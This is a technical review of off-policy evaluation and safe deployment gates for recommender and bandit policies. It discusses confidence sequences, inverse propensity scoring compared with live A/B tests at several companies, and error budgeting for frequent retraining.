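Whitehouse and colleagues estimate a different quantity, the gap between the best policy in some class and a baseline. An operator can use it to judge whether personalisation is worth the effort before having a candidate policy. The obvious method, learning the best policy from the whole log and scoring it on the same log, brings back the winner's curse. In their simulation, 30% of people responded equally well to both treatments, which left many policies tied for best. The method's nominal 95% interval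 contained the true gap only 51% to 66% of the time, and larger samples didn't improve this. On a dataset of joke ratings, coverage was between 2% and 10%.

Whitehouse and colleagues' method learns a policy from the records so far, scores it with IPS on the next records, and repeats. It works like progressive validation but gives noisier records less weight. The learned policies are always slightly worse than the best one, which biases the estimate downward. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that in large logs this bias shrinks faster than the width of the interval, for any $\alpha$ below 1.

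The proof is less reassuring for logs of ordinary size. With 2,000 to 15,000 records, coverage was close to 95% for $\alpha$ up to 0.25, but only about 77% to 82% at $\alpha = 0.5$. A competing method had better coverage at $\alpha = 0.5$, but its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. A reanalysis of a job-assistance experiment in Jordan gave more cautious estimates than the original study but still found a benefit from personalisation among Syrian refugees. The method is best supported when a site keeps a fixed share of random choices, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 0. Even then, the interval is valid at only one sample size, and it can't be used to certify the latest policy.

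### Choosing among several policies at any time

An operator with several candidate policies can monitor them all and discard the worse ones as evidence accumulates. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) does this using the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. Each of $m$ policies gets a confidence sequence with error rate $\delta/m$. A policy is discarded when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its policy's true value at every look, and in that case the rule never discards the best policy. If one policy is strictly best, the others are eventually discarded.

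With $\Delta$ for the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, the number of records this takes grows roughly like

$$\frac{\ln m + \ln\ln(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Halving the gap therefore about quadruples the wait, while adding policies lengthens it only slightly. The formula assumes that the variance of the weighted rewards doesn't keep growing, which a fixed minimum of exploration ensures.

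In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared this rule with a study whose sample size was fixed in advance to give a 90% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. When the true gap was 25% larger than planned, the rule needed about 20% fewer records on average. When the gap was two or three times as large as planned, it needed about 60% to 80% fewer. The fixed studies used conservative bounds from the same family, so the reduction would be smaller compared with a fixed study that used a normal approximation.

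Molitor also replayed an experiment on misinformation with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight policies assigned a single treatment to everyone.

| Policy | Dropped after about |
|---|---|
| Video training | 1,000 users |
| Fact-checking tips from AfricaCheck | 1,000 users |
| Emotion suppression | 4,000 users |
| Deliberation nudge | 11,000 users |
| No intervention | 13,000 users |
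| Accuracy nudge, pledge, tips from Facebook | Never |

The original study identified the accuracy nudge and the Facebook tips as the best policies. The replay couldn't distinguish them from the pledge, but it would have detected the two worst policies before a tenth of the users had taken part.

Molitor's rule requires a list of policies fixed at the start, but a site that retrains adds new ones all day. The site can evaluate each new policy only on records that arrived after its training, and must give it its own share of the permitted error. If policy number $k$ gets the share $1/(k(k+1))$, the total stays within 5% however many follow. For the test against a known baseline on the ten-story page, the 288th policy would then need about a million visits on average, where a single policy needed 210,000. A site with 1,000 visits per second collects a million in 17 minutes and trains three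 more policies in that time. At Complex's 35,000 recommendation events a day, it would take about a month.

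## Checking the estimates against live tests

A lower bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the operator can't check all of them from the log. Before using estimates to decide which policies to deploy, the operator should compare them with live results for policies that have served visitors.

### Scoring policies that went live

To check the estimator against a past A/B test, the analyst estimates the new policy's value from the baseline group's log alone, then compares the estimate with the average reward in the group that got the new policy. Both groups come from the same days, so drift can't explain a gap between the two numbers. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, did this for 39 tests at the advertising company Criteo. Estimating each baseline from the new policy's log as well would not have added independent comparisons,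 because both would use the same live result.

The live average is also noisy. Suppose the ten-story page runs its earlier candidate on 100,000 live visits, and IPS estimates the candidate's value from 100,000 logged visits. The standard error is 0.07 points for the live average and 0.28 for the estimate, so their difference has a standard error of 0.29, and a prediction of 5.5% is compatible with a live result of 5.1%. With only 5,000 live visits, a correct 95% interval around the IPS estimate would contain the live average just 81% of the time. The analyst should widen the interval to allow for both sources of noise before counting misses. In 20 tests, correct 95% intervals miss about once on average, and four or more misses happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But 20 tests are a weak check, because even if the intervals covered only 80%, four or more misses would occur just 59% of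 the time.

Checking whether an offline estimate has the same sign as the live result is useful only where the live test found a clear winner. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that 58% of the payment company's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, and a random guess would match the sign of a pure-noise result half the time. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) sorts past experiments into those with a known winner, inconclusive ones, and A/A tests, which serve the same system to both groups. It then counts sign errors, missed improvements and false alarms separately. The paper uses this method to assess live metrics, but the same sorting suits offline estimates. The A/A tests add little offline, because scoring a logging policy on its own log gives every record a weight of 1. The set should also include tests that the new policy lost,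 since a method that always predicts an improvement would be right on every test the new policy won.

The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret because of the winner's curse. Suppose the true differences from the baseline are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and IPS adds error with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. When IPS predicts a gain of 0.6 points, the true gain is then about 0.2 points on average, so a live test that shows a smaller gain than predicted doesn't necessarily mean the log is faulty.

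Past live tests are also a selected sample. If engineers test only candidates with good offline scores, the record contains none of the improvements they wrongly rejected because of low scores. To estimate how often this happens, the operator has to run live tests on a few rejected candidates, chosen at random from those that pose no obvious danger.

### When the live test is the one that's wrong

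Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated an A/B test 10,000 times in which policy B was better than policy A. When the two policies were fairly similar, comparing the group averages picked the wrong one in 27.49% of trials, while IPS on policy A's log alone did so in 9.05%. The IPS estimate of B was noisier than B's live average, but the offline estimates of A and B both came from A's log, so much of their noise cancelled in the difference. If two policies barely differ and the IPS estimate contradicts the live test, the live test may be wrong.

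Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, makes the live comparison less noisy by ignoring visits on which both policies would choose alike. If a share $p$ of visits goes to the candidate and the rest to the baseline $\pi_b$, the test as a whole behaves like one logging policy, and each reward gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_b(a \mid x)}{p\,\pi(a \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi_b(a \mid x)}$$

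With the best constant subtracted from the rewards, the variance is never higher than that of the ordinary comparison. If the two policies on the ten-story page make no random choices and agree on 70% of visits, detecting a rise from 5% to 5.25% takes about 72,000 visits instead of 240,000. However, the formula uses recorded probabilities, so an error in them could distort both the estimate and the check. The plain difference in averages doesn't depend on them, so it is safer for validation.

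### What the published comparisons found

Li and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. Their policy decides which corrected versions of a misspelled query a search engine should try. For a week in late 2013, they randomized this choice for a small share of users, always keeping the top-ranked correction and including each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They collected about 15 million records this way. During the same week, other users got a fixed policy, and the team compared the IPS estimates for that policy with its live results. IPS came close to the live value of the main metric on each of the seven days, while the unweighted average of the matching records was much further off. Estimated click rates also matched the live rates by day, by position on the page and by time since the query. The team then used IPS to choose a new model, which beat the highly tuned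 production system in a two-week A/B test.

The conditions were favorable because there was a lot of exploration and the accuracy check tested the estimated value of one policy rather than a small difference between two policies.

Criteo's system was much harder to evaluate because it fills banners with ranked lists of products, which makes the number of possible actions enormous. Without a cap on the weights, the intervals were too wide for any decision. In one test that Gilotte and colleagues examined, detecting a 1% improvement required a cap below 100 to control the noise but above $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small bias, and they chose 100.

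| Estimator, weights capped at 100 | Correlation with live differences | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped IPS | −0.15 | 64% |
| Divided by the total capped weight | 0.24 | 33% |
| The same, within groups of similar contexts | 0.36 | 28% |
| Rescaled separately in each context | 0.49 | 16% |

Dividing by the total weight applies the same correction for the cap to every customer, which is wrong if the cap affects some of them more than others. In Gilotte and colleagues' example, registered customers are a tenth of the audience, and a new policy raises their value from 10 to 12. Every other customer's value is 1 under either policy. If the cap removes 30% of the registered customers' weight, the estimate for the new policy is 1.8, below the old policy's 1.9, although its true value is 2.1. Rescaling separately in each context fixes this example, but a correlation of 0.49 with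 the live results still accounts for only about a quarter of their variation.

Adyen's policy adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to authorize them. Egg compared offline estimates with a year of completed A/B tests. The weekly correlation was above 0.8 for both IPS and self-normalized IPS, around zero for the doubly robust estimator, and negative for the reward model alone. Egg attributes the IPS results to the amount of data, since most of the variance disappeared at around a million transactions. A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because estimates that were always double the A/B results would correlate perfectly. Adyen uses the estimates to choose which candidates to test live.

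*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) reports a live test with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. Its estimator weights each interaction by how likely users were to see the video in its new position compared with its old one. For the new policy, the correlation between estimated and live daily results ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the feed and the reward, with at most seven days in each comparison. The estimates also had the correct sign for all 20 differences examined. But these differences covered only four rewards on five days of one experiment, and the researchers had selected them because the new policy was already a clear winner.

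Amazon Music also published estimates that missed. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences*, Weaver, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) varied how often the service plays a new release instead of the highest-scoring track. In a 14-day test of five settings, self-normalized IPS correctly predicted the direction of every change, though playing new releases more often was almost certain to increase their plays. The estimated sizes were far from the live results. At the highest setting, the estimated increase in successful new-release plays was 732%, while the live increase was 62%. A second test compared four newly trained policies with the one in use, after each had been tuned to keep new-release plays roughly level.

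| Policy | Listening, predicted | Listening, live | New-release plays, predicted | New-release plays, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77% | −0.38% | +4.55% | −2.75% |
| 2 | −1.74% | −1.58% | 0.00% | −6.48% |
| 3 | −1.99% | −1.62% | +2.27% | +0.95% |
| 4 | −0.15% | +0.28% | −2.44% | +0.08% |

The listening estimates put the four policies in the right order, but a gate would have rejected policy 4, which did slightly better than the deployed policy. The estimates for new releases were of little use. Weaver and colleagues suspect that this was due to high variance and a difference in units, since rewards were logged per track but totaled per customer in the live test.

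In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*, Guha and Pathak (2025) used two earlier A/B tests to predict the result of a third, which compared two policies for setting auction payments. The predicted direction of the difference matched the observed one. However, they used models trained to imitate the policies instead of logged propensities, and one test is very little evidence.

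This literature probably makes offline estimates look better than they are. Most of it comes from companies assessing their own systems, and a team whose estimates failed has little reason to write a paper. Li and colleagues refer readers to "a few successful cases" in a longer report, and the Adyen and auction papers each present a success. The Criteo study is more informative because it draws on a history of tests that includes losses, though it also promotes a new estimator. Some papers on offline testing in general do report contradictions. Klimashevskaia, Alvsvag and colleagues (2025), for example, found that an A/B test on a video streaming platform contradicted their earlier offline experiment.

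### One visitor's outcome depends on what others see

Some mismatches remain even if every propensity is correct. IPS assumes that the reward from one visit doesn't depend on the choices made for other visitors, which is false when they share a limited resource. Suppose an advertiser pays for at most 1,000 clicks a day and the baseline produces 500. IPS predicts 2,000 for the candidate. A live test on a tenth of the traffic seems to confirm this, because the candidate's group produces 200 clicks and the baseline's group produces 450, and the total is within the budget. When the candidate serves everyone, the budget runs out after 1,000 clicks.

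The operator can address this by splitting the budget along with the traffic. The candidate's group would then run out of budget at 100 clicks, and the limit would show up during the test. Where buyers compete for the same goods, the operator can assign whole regions to one policy or the other, but this leaves fewer units to compare, which makes the result noisier.

Policies can also interfere through their training data. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five learning methods choosing among 11 items with click rates from 5% to 15%. When all five learned from one pooled log, methods that hardly explored did very well because they learned from the others' exploration. When each method learned only from its own choices, Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, came first, and epsilon-greedy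 rose from last place to second. Separate logs remove the distortion but leave each method with less data. Progressive validation on an exploration log has a similar flaw, since the learner benefits from exploration it wouldn't do itself.

### A choice that changes later visits

An IPS estimate also misleads if the new policy changes how often readers come back. Suppose a candidate policy favors sensational headlines and raises the click rate from 5% to 5.5%, but regular readers tire of them and visit 8.5 times a month instead of 10. The IPS estimate correctly shows a 10% rise in clicks per visit, but monthly clicks per reader fall by 6.5%.

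The short-video platform had a version of this problem within single sessions. Tapping a video in the main feed takes the user into a second feed, so whether someone finishes a video depends heavily on what else the feed offers. The 0.17 correlation mentioned above was for finished videos in the main feed.

A live test can detect such effects if it assigns users instead of visits, counts rewards per user and runs long enough for habits to change. That can take a long time, as in the Facebook experiment whose result reversed between its first month and its second year. To detect these effects offline, the analyst would have to treat each user's whole history as one record and multiply its weights together, which usually makes the estimate far noisier.

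### A reward that leaves something out

Comparing predicted clicks with live clicks can't establish that clicks were the right thing to count. Amazon Music's main reward is the number of seconds a customer listens to a track, but the company also wants people to discover new music, and new releases start with little listening history. Weaver and colleagues therefore scored a second reward from the same log, equal to 1 if the track was a new release and the customer played at least 30 seconds of it. For a policy that plays the best new release with probability $p$ and the highest-scoring track otherwise, the IPS estimate of either reward is

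$$\hat V(\pi_p) = (1-p)\,\hat V(\pi_{\text{top}}) + p\,\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{top}}$ always plays the highest-scoring track and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ always plays a new release if there is one. Two estimates per reward are therefore enough to trace the trade-off for every $p$. The operator can then require a minimum on one reward while maximizing the other, but a rare reward gives a noisy estimate, as the second Amazon test showed. If the outcome that matters arrives months later, the operator needs live tests that last long enough to show whether the short-term reward still ranks the policies correctly.

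### Actions that did not exist

A log from last week has no record of a story published this morning. Large recommenders have the same problem whenever the component that picks a shortlist from the catalog changes, because the new shortlist contains items the old one never offered. As with any missing overlap, IPS assigns these items zero value, and the doubly robust estimator relies on the reward model's prediction for them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, propose two other methods. One drops the new actions and scales up the candidate policy's remaining probabilities. The other weights groups of similar actions, with at least one old action in each group to stand in for the new ones.

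Suppose a candidate shows a new story on 20% of visits and old stories on the rest. The new story gets a 10% click rate and the old stories get 5%, so the candidate's true value is 6%.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| IPS | 4.0% |
| Dropping the new story and scaling up the rest | 5.0% |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 7% for the new story | 5.4% |
| Using a similar old story with an 8% click rate | 5.6% |

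If nobody ever clicked on the new story, the true value would be 4%, but every estimate in the table would stay the same. The methods differ only in what they assume about the new story. Natsubori and colleagues' pooling method can help if the story was already available somewhere similar, such as another country. Otherwise, the operator can learn about the new story only by showing it to some visitors.

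## Deciding whether a new policy may be deployed

A deployment gate uses a bound on a candidate policy's value to decide whether to deploy it. Before any records arrive, the operator chooses the baseline, the margin by which the candidate must beat it, and a tolerable error rate. While the candidate is in staging, the logging policy keeps serving every visitor, and a program updates a confidence sequence for the candidate's gain, which is its value minus the baseline's. Suppose the operator of the ten-story page requires a gain of at least 0.1 clicks per hundred visits.

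| Interval for the gain (clicks per hundred visits) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | Deploy, because the whole interval is above the margin |
| −0.6 to 0.05 | Discard, because the whole interval is below it |
| −0.2 to 0.8 | Keep collecting |

A candidate whose true gain is close to the margin could stay in staging indefinitely, so the gate also needs a time limit. On a site that retrains often, a newer candidate usually arrives before the limit expires.

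Deploying a bad candidate harms visitors, while discarding a good one only loses an improvement. The operator can therefore set a strict error rate for the lower bound and a looser one for the upper bound.

### The baseline and the margin

The margin should reflect the cost of deployment. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest comparing the bounds on a policy's gain with the cost of developing and deploying it. If a deployment takes staff time worth 10,000 clicks and the policy will serve ten million visits, the policy must gain 0.1 clicks per hundred visits to break even. A policy that lasts five minutes at 1,000 visits per second serves only 300,000 visits and would have to gain 3.3 clicks per hundred. Frequent deployment therefore makes sense only if each deployment costs almost nothing.

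A margin can also be negative. An operator who refreshes a policy to keep up with the news may accept a small possible loss, because the old policy is getting worse anyway. But small losses can add up. If each new policy only has to get 99% of its predecessor's clicks, twenty deployments could reduce clicks by 18%. Comparing every candidate with the same trusted fallback prevents this, as long as the logging policy still explores the fallback's choices.

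The candidate's estimate and the baseline's average should come from the same log. If the operator compares this week's estimate with last month's average, a busy news week could make the candidate look better than it is.

### Exploration has to count on both sides

A candidate scored without exploration has an unfair advantage over the log's average reward, which includes it.

On the original ten-story page, the policy in service earns 7.3 clicks per hundred visits with its 10% of random choices and would earn 7.5 without them. If the engineer submits an exact copy of this policy, scored without exploration, the copy will have a gain of 0.2 clicks per hundred visits that comes only from leaving out the random choices. Because the two policies nearly always agree, the estimate of that gain has little noise, and under the normal bound the copy would have an even chance of passing the gate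 after only about 2,200 visits. At MSN's exploration rate of 33%, the gain from leaving out the random choices would be 0.8 clicks per hundred visits, or 12%.

The operator can fix this by scoring the candidate with the exploration it will have in service. A copy of the current policy then has a weight of 1 on every record, so its estimated gain is always zero and it never passes. The operator could also score both policies without exploration, but this would overstate the gain visitors get. If both policies explore 10% of the time, the gain in service is 90% of the gain without exploration.

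### 657 records without risk, or 440 with it

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested such a gate on a large dataset derived from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The contexts were images, the actions were the ten possible labels, and the reward was 1 for the correct label. They trained two classifiers on the first million images. The logging policy was a linear model whose probabilities they multiplied by 0.9 and then increased by 0.01 each, which capped the weights at 100. The candidate was a more flexible model that labeled about 94% of images correctly. Its true gain over the logging policy was about 0.17.

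The gate used a 99% confidence sequence for the gain, with results averaged over five runs of 10,000 records each. The lower bound rose above zero after 657 records. A simulated A/B test that also allowed continuous monitoring at the same confidence level needed 440 records, 220 from each policy.

The gate needed about 50% more records than the A/B test, but the candidate served none of them. Which method loses less reward depends on how often candidates are bad. If the candidate is good, the gate loses 0.17 rewards on each of 657 decisions, about 112 in all, while the A/B test loses 37 because half its traffic already goes to the better policy. If the candidate is worse by the same amount, the A/B test loses about 37 rewards and the gate loses none. At these sample sizes, the gate loses less on average only if more than two thirds of candidates are bad. An operator might still prefer the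 gate, since visitors never see a harmful candidate.

The comparison also seems to count exploration only for the logging policy. The gate compares the candidate with the log's average, which includes random labels, but the candidate's value of 0.94 does not include them. A gain of 0.17 implies that the logging policy earned about 0.77. If the candidate had explored as much, it would have earned about 0.85, and the gain would have been about 0.09. Detecting a gain half as large usually takes about four times as many records.

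The experiment also doesn't show how the gate performs under ordinary conditions. The gain of 17 percentage points is far larger than the half point at stake on the ten-story page, where a test against a known baseline took about 210,000 visits on average. The propensities were exact, the rewards arrived at once, and the images came from a fixed collection, so nothing could drift. Because the candidate was better in every run, the runs don't show how often the gate would pass a bad one, and any assurance about that comes from the theorem and its assumptions.

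### Searching for a candidate that can pass

The gate above tests a candidate policy that has already been chosen. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combines the search for a candidate with the test. The user sets a minimum value and an error rate $\delta$, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "no solution found". The probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$.

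The method uses a fifth of the log to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. During the search, it predicts the lower bound each policy would get on the test records, then picks the policy with the highest self-normalized estimate among those predicted to pass. When data are scarce, it searches only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, to avoid overfitting the small training set.

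In this method, each record is a whole sequence of decisions. On mountain car, the hill-climbing problem, the algorithm found an improvement with 900 sequences using the capped empirical Bernstein bound, and with 400 when it searched only mixtures. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the error by resampling the records, needed as few as 50 in the repeated version of the method, but it has no strict guarantee. In the repeated version, the share of wrongly approved policies was below 0.6% on mountain car and zero on a small grid problem and an advertising problem, against a permitted 5%. These low rates are only weak evidence of safety because all three problems left a lot of room for improvement, so probably few of the tested policies were just below the minimum, where mistakes are most likely.

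The minimum in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's value, which the test treated as exact. If that estimate is too low by chance, a policy worse than the initial one can pass. Bounding the difference between the two policies' values avoids this problem.

The repeated version deploys each approved policy, collects more data and searches again. To keep the guarantee, it must discard the test records after each approval, because they influenced which policy ran next. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept these records because they expected the bias to be small compared with the benefit of a larger test set. The strict guarantee then covers only the first change of policy.

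*High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At $\delta = 5\%$, the corrected bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### Deploying when the bounds separate

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes a gate for search engines and similar systems. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) trains a new policy on the deployed policy's log. After every record, SEA computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance and an upper bound on the deployed policy's. It deploys the new policy once the lower bound reaches the upper bound. The new policy then generates the log, so the system begins to explore actions that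 the old policy rarely chose.

The theorem guarantees that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% at the paper's setting of $\delta = 5\%$. This guarantee covers only one moment, but the algorithm checks after every record. The bound also requires a policy chosen independently of the records used to compute it, but the new policy is trained on those records. In practice, the empirical Bernstein bound is so conservative that Jagerman and colleagues observed no harmful deployments.

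They also ran a version that compared the two point estimates without any bounds. They note that companies commonly do something similar by deploying a policy after it scores well on held-out data. The table shows the reward each version earned above the baseline on three classification tasks in which a correct label always earned 1.

| Dataset | 10,000 rounds, with bounds | 10,000 rounds, without | A million rounds, with bounds | A million rounds, without |
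|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 1,721 | 2,087 | 337,578 | 341,920 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,083 | 1,936 | 540,070 | 564,201 |
| RCV1 news articles | 573 | 947 | 282,127 | 322,481 |

The version without bounds earned more on every dataset and did not perform worse than the baseline in any experiment. However, the researchers had weakened the baselines by training them on only 1% of the data for classification and 0.1% for ranking, so almost anything learned from the log would beat them. Bounds are more useful when the baseline is well tuned and many candidates are slightly worse than it.

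In the ranking experiments, SEA's caution prevented some losses but also some improvements. When simulated users clicked almost at random, SEA never deployed a new policy on two of the three datasets, although methods that explored freely improved there. On the third, one of these methods fell below the baseline early on, and SEA was right not to deploy a new policy then.

### Keeping the baseline where the evidence is thin

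The gates above accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole, even if it is clearly better for some visitors and its effect on others is uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the new policy fall back to the baseline wherever the evidence is weak.

Their method learns the best policy it can from one half of the training data and collects all the others that score nearly as well. If these policies disagree about which action to take for a visitor, the data don't show which is better. The method uses the collection to build policies that abstain in such cases, then chooses among them using the other half of the training data. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often the chosen policy abstains, and the baseline decides whenever it does.

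Since the best bonus is unknown, they try several, from smallest to largest, and test each resulting policy on separate records. They divide the error rate among the policies and deploy the first policy whose gain has a normal lower bound above zero. Dividing the error rate among the five bonuses in their simulations raises the multiplier in that bound from 1.645 to 2.33.

The ten-story page shows why abstention can be worth the stricter test. Suppose the candidate departs from the default story on 30% of visits. On a third of those, the new story has a click rate of 10% instead of 5%, and on the rest it makes no difference. The full candidate gains half a click per hundred visits and needs about 110,000 visits for an even chance of passing. A version that departs only where the new story helps has the same gain and half the variance, so it needs about 55,000. Testing five versions instead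 of one roughly doubles that number, back to about 110,000. Abstention therefore reduces the number of visits needed when useless departures are more common than in this example, or when some of them do harm.

In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the abstention method wrongly approved a policy at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, a simple approach that tested only the policy with the highest estimate did better. With 1,000 records or more, the abstention method found improvements more often than that approach or the 2015 method, and the improvements were larger. The abstention method handles only two actions so far, and Sawarni and colleagues leave open how to run it efficiently with common kinds of policy such as decision trees.

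### Making room for new actions

A strict gate makes it hard to introduce new actions, such as new stories, because IPS assigns them zero value. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) trained policies while requiring a lower bound on their value to exceed 95% of the logging policy's value. The policies stayed safe but hardly ever chose new actions, even when the logging policy was worse than random choice.

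Their alternative applies the requirement to the average over several deployments. With $C$ for the minimum value and $L(\pi_k)$ for the lower bound on the next policy, deployment $k$ may go ahead if

$$L(\pi_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\bar r_j > kC$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average reward that policy $j$ earned in service. Good results build up a surplus that later policies can spend on exploration.

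Suppose the minimum for the ten-story page is 4.75 clicks per hundred visits, and the first two deployments average 5.5 each. The third then needs a lower bound of 3 × 4.75 − 11, or 3.25. A policy that shows a brand-new story on 20% of visits, and old stories with a 5% click rate on the rest, has an IPS estimate of about 4.0. It would fail the usual minimum but passes here if its lower bound is less than 0.75 below the estimate. Even if nobody clicks on the new story, the three deployments average 5.0. Visitors during the third deployment would still get a worse page. The rule also treats the earlier averages as exact.

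Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on a dataset of Wikipedia articles, running each test 30 times. The actions were 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them new. Values are relative to the logging policy.

| Method | Logging policy | Runs below the minimum | Value | Share of new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | Poor | 30 | 0.84 | 17% |
| One deployment | Poor | 0 | 1.09 | 9% |
| Five deployments | Poor | 0 | 1.03 | 11% |
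| Fixed 5% of new actions | Poor | 0 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Reward model alone | Near-optimal | 30 | 0.56 | 13% |
| One deployment | Near-optimal | 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| Five deployments | Near-optimal | 2 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Fixed 5% of new actions | Near-optimal | 0 | 0.98 | 5% |

With a poor logging policy, spreading exploration over five deployments introduced more new actions and still beat the old policy. A near-optimal logging policy left little surplus value to give up for exploration, and in that case reserving 5% of decisions for new actions tried more of them, had a slightly higher value and never fell below the minimum. A mature news site is probably closer to the second case, and a fixed share of traffic for new stories is also much easier to explain to its editors.

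### Budgeting errors for 288 candidates a day

The earlier figure of about 14 false passes a day, at a 5% error rate, applies when none of the site's 288 candidates is better than the baseline. If instead a tenth of them are real improvements, each with an 80% chance of passing, and the rest are exactly as good as the baseline, about 23 improvements and 13 of the others pass. More than a third of the deployed policies are then no better than the baseline.

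The table shows how dividing the permitted error among the day's candidate policies affects a candidate that gains half a click per hundred visits, using the normal approximation.

| Candidates tested per day | Error rate for each | Chance of passing with 260,000 visits | Visits for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 260,000 |
| 24 | 0.21% | 35% | 580,000 |
| 288 | 0.017% | 14% | 820,000 |

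If the budget covers all 288 candidates, only about four of the day's 29 improvements pass on 260,000 visits. Testing one candidate an hour gives each tested candidate a better chance of passing, and the operator loses little if successive candidates are nearly identical.

A daily budget that resets at midnight limits the chance of a bad deployment to 5% per day, which still allows about 18 days a year with at least one bad deployment. The shares $1/(k(k+1))$ described earlier limit the total chance across all future candidates to 5%, but they shrink so fast that candidate 288 gets an error rate of 0.00006%. Few operators need such a strict limit when they can reverse a bad deployment within minutes.

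The 5% rate also applies only to candidates that perform exactly as well as the baseline. With 260,000 visits, a candidate that earns 0.2 fewer clicks per hundred visits would pass about 0.4% of the time. Where a deployment is quick and easy to reverse, a loose gate may therefore do less harm than a strict one that blocks most improvements, especially when content changes quickly. A one-day-old policy at MSN earned 73% as many clicks as a fresh one, so holding back every update for a day would have lost more clicks than deploying most bad candidates.

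The operator can limit how much each routine update changes. An update that alters the choice on 3% of visits can lose at most the clicks the current policy gets on those visits. At a typical click rate of 5%, that is 0.15 clicks per hundred visits. Checking this limit requires no records of the new choices and uses none of the error budget. But many small changes can add up to a large one, so the operator should also limit how much the policy differs from a fixed fallback. The operator can then reserve the full statistical gate for candidates that exceed the limit.

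Some recent methods test a group of candidates together. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers how many answers a language model should generate before a scoring model picks the best. It computes lower bounds on the gain that hold for all the options at once and chooses the option with the highest bound, or a single answer if no bound is above zero. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses language models to write rules for restocking inventory. It deploys the rule with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound reaches a threshold. This favors rules with more potential, while the threshold protects against poor ones.

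### Azure Personalizer

Azure Personalizer offered a simpler form of staging until its retirement in October 2026. In *apprentice mode*, the service always returned the action that the application's existing logic would have chosen, while its model learned to imitate those choices. Microsoft's *Configure learning behavior* advised customers to switch to online mode, where the model made the choices, once it matched that logic about 75–85% of the time. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* listed the metrics customers could monitor, including the ratio of the model's reward to the baseline's over the latest 1,000 events.

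Matching the old logic shows that the data are arriving and that the model has learned something, but not that it is better. At an 80% match, the model chooses a different action on a fifth of visits, and those choices could be better or much worse. Apprentice mode couldn't reveal which, because it never showed the model's alternatives. Training in this mode also didn't use rewards, so it didn't favor better actions over the customary ones.

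Microsoft's Personalizer service could evaluate policies offline once a customer had switched to online mode and exploration had built up a suitable log. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.1*, the evaluation compared the current policy with the customer's baseline, random choice and alternative learning settings, and could result in keeping the current policy. The results included a confidence interval for the average reward, but Microsoft warned customers that these estimates are "computed instead of measured" and rest on past data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers' resources in September 2023 and recommends an open-source replacement called learning-loop.

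### Checks before a limited release

A policy with a good lower bound can still be too slow, or fail in ways that the reward doesn't capture. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) combines the statistical test with operational limits. The system retrieves notes for AI programming agents on how developers fixed similar bugs. A fixed formula ranks the notes, while a learned policy runs in the background and records how it would have ranked them.

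| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Enough logged records support the learned policy | Block |
| The rate of wrongly matched notes is below a limit | Block |
| The 95% lower bound beats the baseline by a margin | Keep in the background |
| 95% of requests finish within a time limit | Block |
| The task is low-risk and outside a protected category | Block |

A policy that passes every check becomes eligible for a *canary release*, in which it serves a small share of requests before it serves the rest. It makes sense to check coverage before the lower bound, because the bound means little if the log lacks support for the policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* also recommends checking coverage first and, if it is poor, delaying deployment until more data arrive.

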